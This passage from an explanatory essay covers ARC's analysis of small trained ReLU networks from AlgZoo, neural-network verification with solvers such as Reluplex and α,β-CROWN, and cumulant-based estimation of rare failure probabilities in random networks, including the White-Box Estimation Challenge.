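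All the errors must therefore be in the two regions where both neurons are active. These surround the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the correct answer changes. The decision boundary would lie exactly on the diagonal only if the two coefficients in each row were equal, which means pa + qc and pb + qd would both equal p + q. ARC found that they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

Many combinations of weights come this close. If p and q are equal and a is 0.5, then c has to be 1.5. If training produced c = 1.501 instead, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ would be 2.001p and 2p, which differ by one part in 2,000. At (1, 1.0003), D would be 2.001p − 2.0006p = 0.0004p, which is positive, so the network would output "position 2" although the smaller number is in position 1.

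### From the coefficients to the error rate

Suppose the coefficient of x₁ is larger than that of x₂ by a fraction ε. The decision boundary is then the line x₂ = (1 + ε)x₁ instead of the diagonal, and the network is wrong for every input between the two lines. How often that happens depends on the angle between them. A line with slope s makes an angle of arctan(s) with the horizontal axis, and arctan increases at a rate of 1/(1 + s²), which is 1/2 at s = 1. A slope that is too large by ε therefore makes the angle too large by ε/2.

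There are two such wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, and together they cover an angle of ε. Two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin, so the probability of landing in one of the wedges is ε divided by the full circle, 2π. With ε = 1/2¹¹, the error rate is

1/(2π × 2¹¹) = 1/12,868,

or about 1 in 13,000. It doesn't matter whether the boundary is too steep or too shallow. ARC found that the rate agrees closely with the one measured by running the network.

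This easily passes the practical test. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. A test on 10,000 random pairs would have a 46% chance of finding no errors. We could also make the estimate almost exact by calculating the coefficients to more digits.

In its surprise accounting, ARC adds up the bits from each check. The signs of the ten weights contribute 10 bits, and comparing a, b, c and d with 1 contributes 4. Checking which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one active neuron contributes another 4. The close agreement in each of the other two regions contributes 11 bits, because a match to one part in 2¹¹ has a probability of about 1 in 2¹¹ by chance. Almost no surprise remains after that, so the total is about 40 bits. The total could be slightly lower, because the table shows that the coefficients in each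 of the four regions differ only by a factor of a, b, c or d. Comparing them therefore repeats the comparison of a, b, c and d with 1, and 36 bits should be enough.

ARC considers this a full explanation because training probably had to make the coefficients agree that closely, which would account for most of the 40 bits. Nobody has measured the bits of optimization, so ARC is judging what is plausible. I find the explanation convincing for a network this small, where the table leaves nothing out.

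### What an accuracy of 99.99% leaves out

The coefficients show where the network's errors occur, which the accuracy figure does not. The network is always right if the two numbers have opposite signs or differ by more than about 0.05%. If they have the same sign and differ by less than that, it is wrong about half the time, because the boundary lies to one side of the diagonal. Someone who used the network to compare nearly identical measurements would get far more errors than 1 in 13,000.

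The network has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by the same positive number multiplies all its outputs by that number and leaves its answer the same. We can therefore work out the error rate for other kinds of input without new tests if we know how often the two inputs are nearly tied.

The formulas also show how to correct the network. The boundary lies exactly on the diagonal if a, b, c and d are all 1, and ARC used this to write a network by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. Because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) is just x₁, its neurons simplify to

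U = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and V = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The outputs are U − V = x₂ − x₁ for position 1 and V − U = x₁ − x₂ for position 2. The output for position 1 is therefore larger exactly when x₁ is the smaller number, so this network is right for every pair that isn't tied. Its outputs also follow a single linear formula over the whole plane, so the task needs only one region, while the trained network used six to approximate it.

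### Why we can't check every region of a larger network

The explanation above covers the regions one at a time, which ARC says stops working as networks get deeper. In the small network, the sign of the first number gives two regions, and the second number cuts each of them into three. If every further number also cut each region into three, a network with ten input numbers would have 2 × 3⁹, or 39,366, regions. With 16 neurons instead of two, each number can make many more cuts.

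Each region needs at least one check, and each check adds about one bit of surprise. The 432-weight network takes up 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight, so training can't have put more bits of optimization into it than that. An explanation that needs 39,366 checks would therefore be too surprising to count as full, even if every check came out right. It would be a list of facts about the network that is longer than the network itself. Sampling would also be much faster than checking so many regions.

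The 32-weight network takes only three numbers as input, but ARC considers checking every region inadequate even for this network. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several regions as one. In the smaller network, for example, if a equalled d, b equalled c and p equalled q, reversing the signs of both inputs would only swap U and V and reverse the sign of D. The three regions with negative x₁ would then mirror the three with positive x₁ and would not need separate checks.

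ARC made two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They are roughly as efficient as sampling, whereas the estimate for the 10-weight network was far more efficient. ARC thinks the explanation is more or less full but is less sure of this than for the smaller network. The analysis led to a better network, built by hand, that makes about one error in 10,000, compared with 150 in 10,000 for the trained one.

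### Running maxima in the 432-weight network

For the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. Neurons 2 and 4 (the numbering starts at 0) receive almost nothing from the other 14 neurons. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. If N2 and N4 are their outputs and x is the new number, then at each step

new N2 ≈ ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 ≈ ReLU(x − N2 − N4).

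Together these two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. Suppose that N2 + N4 equals M, the largest number so far (or zero, if all of them were negative). The new N2 is then M. The new N4 is ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of M and x, which is the updated maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so this holds at every step. Here it is for four numbers:

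| New number | N2 | N4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

N2 is always one step behind, so it doesn't yet include the previous number. Neuron 7 subtracts the new number from N2 + N4 and applies ReLU, which gives the difference between the maximum of all the numbers so far and the new number. Neuron 6 does the same with N2 alone, so its maximum leaves out the previous number.

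After the last row of the table, neuron 7 outputs 2 − 1 = 1, and neuron 6 outputs 0. Leaving out the third number lowers the maximum from 2 to 1, so the third number must be the largest and the second-largest must be 1. This is why maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. Neuron 1 combines neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 to calculate another such maximum, which leaves out the number before the previous one.

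ARC extended the idea to a handmade network of 22 neurons, which calculates all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate. But this doesn't show that the trained network works the same way. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the handmade one. Five of the 16 trained neurons have the simple descriptions above, while most of the other 11 receive substantial inputs from many neurons. The simple descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

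Most importantly, ARC could not turn the descriptions into an estimate of the network's accuracy. They don't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling would be a major research breakthrough, and offers the problem as a challenge to other researchers. A solution would probably have to combine descriptions of neurons with the methods used on the smaller networks, and an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

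Other researchers set a different standard. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This doesn't contradict ARC's result, because we understand neurons 2 and 4 well in Cammarata's sense but still can't calculate how often the network is wrong.

### Attempts by readers

Two readers of ARC's *AlgZoo* posted partial analyses of the 432-weight network. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula for what they receive from the hidden layer, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some groups of inputs. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the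 second-largest number's position.

The other reader, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces the accuracy. When Keane set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers, which should not affect the answer. Keane discovered this by changing the inputs, not from the weights or the network's original accuracy.

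Keane then used the weights to study how the network tells positions apart. After a large number arrives, the same neurons tend to be active at each later step, whatever the number's exact size. For given positions of the two largest numbers, we can therefore multiply the remaining steps into one matrix, as with the local linear model in the first section. There are only 90 ways to place the largest and second-largest numbers among ten positions, far fewer than the number of regions. The matrices are also simple. If the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the outputs, and if it comes second, a single direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

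A reply asked Keane to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane's comments don't include such an estimate. The formulas contain only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no errors on sequences with only those two. Explaining the 4.7% of answers that are wrong would require adding the effect of the other eight numbers, which brings back many of the regions that the simplification removed.

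Nobody appears to have published a solution since, whether found by people or AI systems, and ARC's blog doesn't announce one. In an overview published by ARC (2026) in June, the researcher Michael Winer writes that he and his colleagues don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding and using a network's structure. He expects good toy examples to help a great deal and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

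ARC has made more progress on wide networks with random weights. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a contest on these networks in June, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The networks are not recurrent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because using the same weights at every step makes some complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance.

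## Can weights show how often a network fails, or prove that it does not?

With a network's weights, we can sometimes prove that the network never fails on a given set of inputs, even an infinite set. Researchers now do this routinely for small networks. If a network does fail on some inputs, we may want to know how often, but measuring the rate of very rare failures takes too many test runs. Researchers can calculate some rare probabilities from the weights instead, though so far only for networks with random weights.

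### A neuron as a choice between two cases

Take the example network again:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5.

Suppose we want to prove that f is positive whenever x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1. We can't test every input in this square, but we can describe the network with linear constraints and use a solver to search for an input where f is zero or negative.

On the square, the second neuron's sum, z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, lies between −2 and 1. Write y for the neuron's output, and s for a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

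y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ s, y ≤ z + 2(1 − s).

If s is 0, then y must be 0 because y ≥ 0 and y ≤ s, and z must be zero or less because y ≥ z. If s is 1, then y must equal z because y ≥ z and y ≤ z + 2(1 − s), and z must be zero or more because y ≥ 0. The first neuron's sum lies between 0 and 3 on the square, so it never switches off and needs no such variable.

We then add the condition f ≤ 0, the opposite of what we want to prove. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they include an input at which f isn't positive. If it shows that no such values exist, f is positive on the whole square. Alex ran this kind of search on the Jane Street puzzle, but the solver never finished.

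Once we fix s for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, which solvers handle quickly. But 300 undecided neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. In the worst case, no known method avoids this exponential growth, because ReLU networks can express logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such neurons, we can build a network that outputs 1 only when its input solves a puzzle with many such conditions. A method that quickly checked every ReLU network would also quickly solve all these puzzles, and nobody knows how to do that.

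### How solvers avoid most of the cases

Many neurons don't need to be split into cases, because rough bounds are enough. For the example, we can try three ways of bounding f from below on the square:

| Treatment of the second neuron | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Its output is at most 1 | −1.5 |
| Its output is at most (z + 2)/3 | −0.83 |
| Split into active and inactive | 0.5 |

The bound in the top row adds the worst value of each neuron separately: 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 + 0.5. It is too low because the two worst values occur at different inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The middle row uses the line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at z = −2 and z = 1. The ReLU never rises above this line, so replacing the neuron with the line gives a linear formula, (16/3)x₁ − (13/3)x₂ + 3.5, that f never falls below. The formula's smallest value, at (0, 1), is still negative.

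In the bottom row, we split the neuron into two cases. When it is inactive, f is 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.5, and when it is active, f is 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5. Both formulas are at least 0.5 everywhere on the square, which completes the proof.

The leading verification tool, α,β-CROWN, works in much the same way. It carries linear bounds through all the layers, tightens them as much as possible, and splits a neuron only where the bounds are inconclusive. After each split it calculates new bounds, which often settle many other neurons.

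### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Reluplex starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU conditions and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 hidden neurons. For nearly all of them, Reluplex proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took hours. The same networks now appear in a MathWorks tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

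An annual competition has compared verification tools since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won both times. A typical problem is to prove that no small change to one particular image of a digit alters the predicted digit. The time limits for a set of problems can total at most six hours, so a set of 100 problems allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes for each.

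The problems still include the aircraft networks, but tools also attempt classifiers of colour photographs, including VGG16 and a vision Transformer. The ranking doesn't show how many of these problems the tools solved, because the best tool on each set gets 100 points whether it solved all the problems or only a few. The answers tools give should be fairly reliable, because a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and giving no answer scores zero. Guessing raises a tool's score only if it is right at least 94% of the time.

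Rounding causes some disagreements between tools. Many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a network may behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed limits. One tool could prove a statement while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require counterexamples to respect the input limits exactly. They still accept a counterexample whose output misses its target by up to 0.0001, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

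A bigger limitation is that we have to describe the inputs in numbers. For example, we can specify every image within 0.007 per pixel of a given image, but not every picture of a boot. Even one rare failure also makes a statement about all inputs false. The 10-weight network from AlgZoo is wrong for about 1 in 13,000 pairs of numbers, so nobody can prove that it is always right. NNV, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues tested, can sometimes calculate the complete set of inputs that violate a statement. We could work out a small network's failure rate from that set, but a large network has too many linear regions.

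### Why sampling misses rare failures

Failure rates are usually estimated by running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. If the network fails on one input in a million, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

ARC gives an example of how knowing a network's structure can help us estimate how often it fails. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. But if we know the three conditions, we can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. This takes about a million samples per condition, or three million in total.

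A million samples per condition is a bare minimum, because there is a 37% chance that a given condition holds in none of them. With 100 million per condition, each of the three estimates would typically be off by 10% and their product by about 17%. That is still only 300 million samples in total, instead of 10¹⁸.

Whether the conditions are independent matters much more. If all three held together for one input in a billion, our estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would be too low by a factor of a billion. Three million samples would have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input, so we would have to use the weights to show that the conditions are independent.

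### Carrying a distribution through the layers

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) They assume that the inputs are independent and standard normal, then approximate the distribution of the neurons' outputs in each layer.

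We can do this by hand for a network with two first-layer neurons, A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂), and one second-layer neuron, C = ReLU(A − B). A and B are each 0 for half of all inputs, and each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The difference A − B therefore has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If it followed a normal distribution, C would have an average of 0.329, but the correct value is 0.282. The estimate is too high because A − B isn't normally distributed. It is exactly 0 for the quarter of inputs where x₁ and x₂ are both negative.

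Cumulants are numbers that summarize the shape of a distribution. The first is the average and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two neurons together. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is related to how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third on are zero. In the example, the third cumulant of A − B is also zero because the distribution is symmetric, but the fourth is not. Including the fourth lowers the estimate for C from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the correct value.

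Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole layers:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the next layer's sums. This step adds no error, because a sum is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Approximate the ReLU by a series of polynomials, and use it to calculate the cumulants of the layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The first cumulant of the final output is the estimate.

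They have to stop at some order of cumulant, because the number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, 65,536 variances and covariances, and about 17 million third-order cumulants, counting different orderings of the same neurons separately. The higher cumulants matter less in a wide random network, because each neuron adds up many small contributions and the sum is close to normal. If we keep cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight.

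### How it compares with sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used ReLU networks. With a width of 256 and two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it used fourth-order cumulants.

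These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize the code.

The advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in each network with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With third-order cumulants, their method took about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, and its typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. At that probability, 5,695 sample runs would give an estimate of zero 99% of the time, because they would include no such event, and an estimate about 100 times too high the rest of the time. The method still beat sampling and three other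 methods at probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

I would be careful about applying this result to real failures. In these networks, the rare event is an unusually large value of a sum whose distribution is nearly bell-shaped, so we can learn a lot about how rare large values are from the bell shape. But a hidden trigger may cause a failure that has nothing to do with the distribution's general shape.

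### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In the contest that Hilton and colleagues announced, each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, compares the estimates with averages over a very large number of sample runs. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The networks changed from round to round:

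| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Weights | Operations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 2.2 × 10¹² |

Each budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, if we count one multiplication and one addition per weight. Computing the reference averages took about 15,000 times the budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

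The best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), though ARC had expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. The organizers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods based on cumulants a better chance.

One contestant surveyed the published Phase 1 methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*, with the help of a language model. Carrying only averages and variances through 32 layers gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, because small errors accumulated across layers. Third-order cumulants improved the estimate by a factor of 46 in 4-layer networks but only 1.3 in 32-layer networks.

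The better published entries used fewer samples or chose them more cleverly. The networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction needs sampling. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions.

Some of the best entries combined sampling with information from the weights. The team with the lowest published error before adjusting for computation used approximate averages and variances to identify which neurons are almost always active, which are almost always inactive and which are in between. It then concentrated its samples on the last group. Another contestant estimated the sixth layer's averages from the weights and compared them with the sampled averages. If the sampled averages happened to be too high, the final estimate was probably off too, and the contestant could correct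 it. This correction reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4.

However, the leaders of Phase 1 published nothing, and their errors were roughly 100 times smaller than the best published error. AIcrowd doesn't appear to have announced final results for either phase by early December 2026, so we don't know whether the winning entries use weights, sampling or both.

An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines the two approaches by adding 75% of an estimate from the network's weights to 25% of one from sampling. This helps because the two methods make different errors. If the errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times as large, these proportions are the best ones and reduce the squared error by 25% compared with the better method alone. The entry reports a reduction of 24.85% from its baseline.

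Even in theory, knowing the weights doesn't always give an advantage over sampling. ARC conjectured that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, and had hoped to show that they can always do slightly better. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger conjecture is false, based on a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. The original conjecture remains open, and the researchers found estimators that do slightly better than sampling on several specific problems.

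### Why trained networks are harder

All the networks in the paper's main experiments and in the contest have random weights, so they don't do anything useful. ARC explains that its method depends on the weights being random. The method starts from a normal distribution and corrects for the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular higher-order cumulants important.

Suppose we toss two fair coins and place a third so that it shows heads exactly when the first two match. Any two of the coins are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as those of three fair coins tossed independently. But all three show heads one time in four, rather than one time in eight. To detect this difference, we need a third-order cumulant. If training linked 20 neurons in a similar way, we would need a cumulant of order 20, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁹ groups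 of 20.

ARC therefore wants to give the estimator advice about which cumulants matter. It hopes to collect this advice during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. ARC conjectures that this would take at most about as much computation as the training itself. Its researchers have made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output layer is trained. Even in these networks, the important cumulants may be of high order.

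Another difficulty is that we have no formula for the distribution of photographs or users' questions, as we do for a normal distribution. We know it only through examples. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with very deep networks and narrow ones.

If ARC solves these problems, it wants to make networks safer by estimating a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its weights, then adjusting the weights to lower the estimate. The plan is meant to work even if nobody has ever seen the model fail, whereas ordinary training can't reduce a failure that never occurs in the training examples.

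Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small scale, using their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the network they were training stopped being random as it learned.
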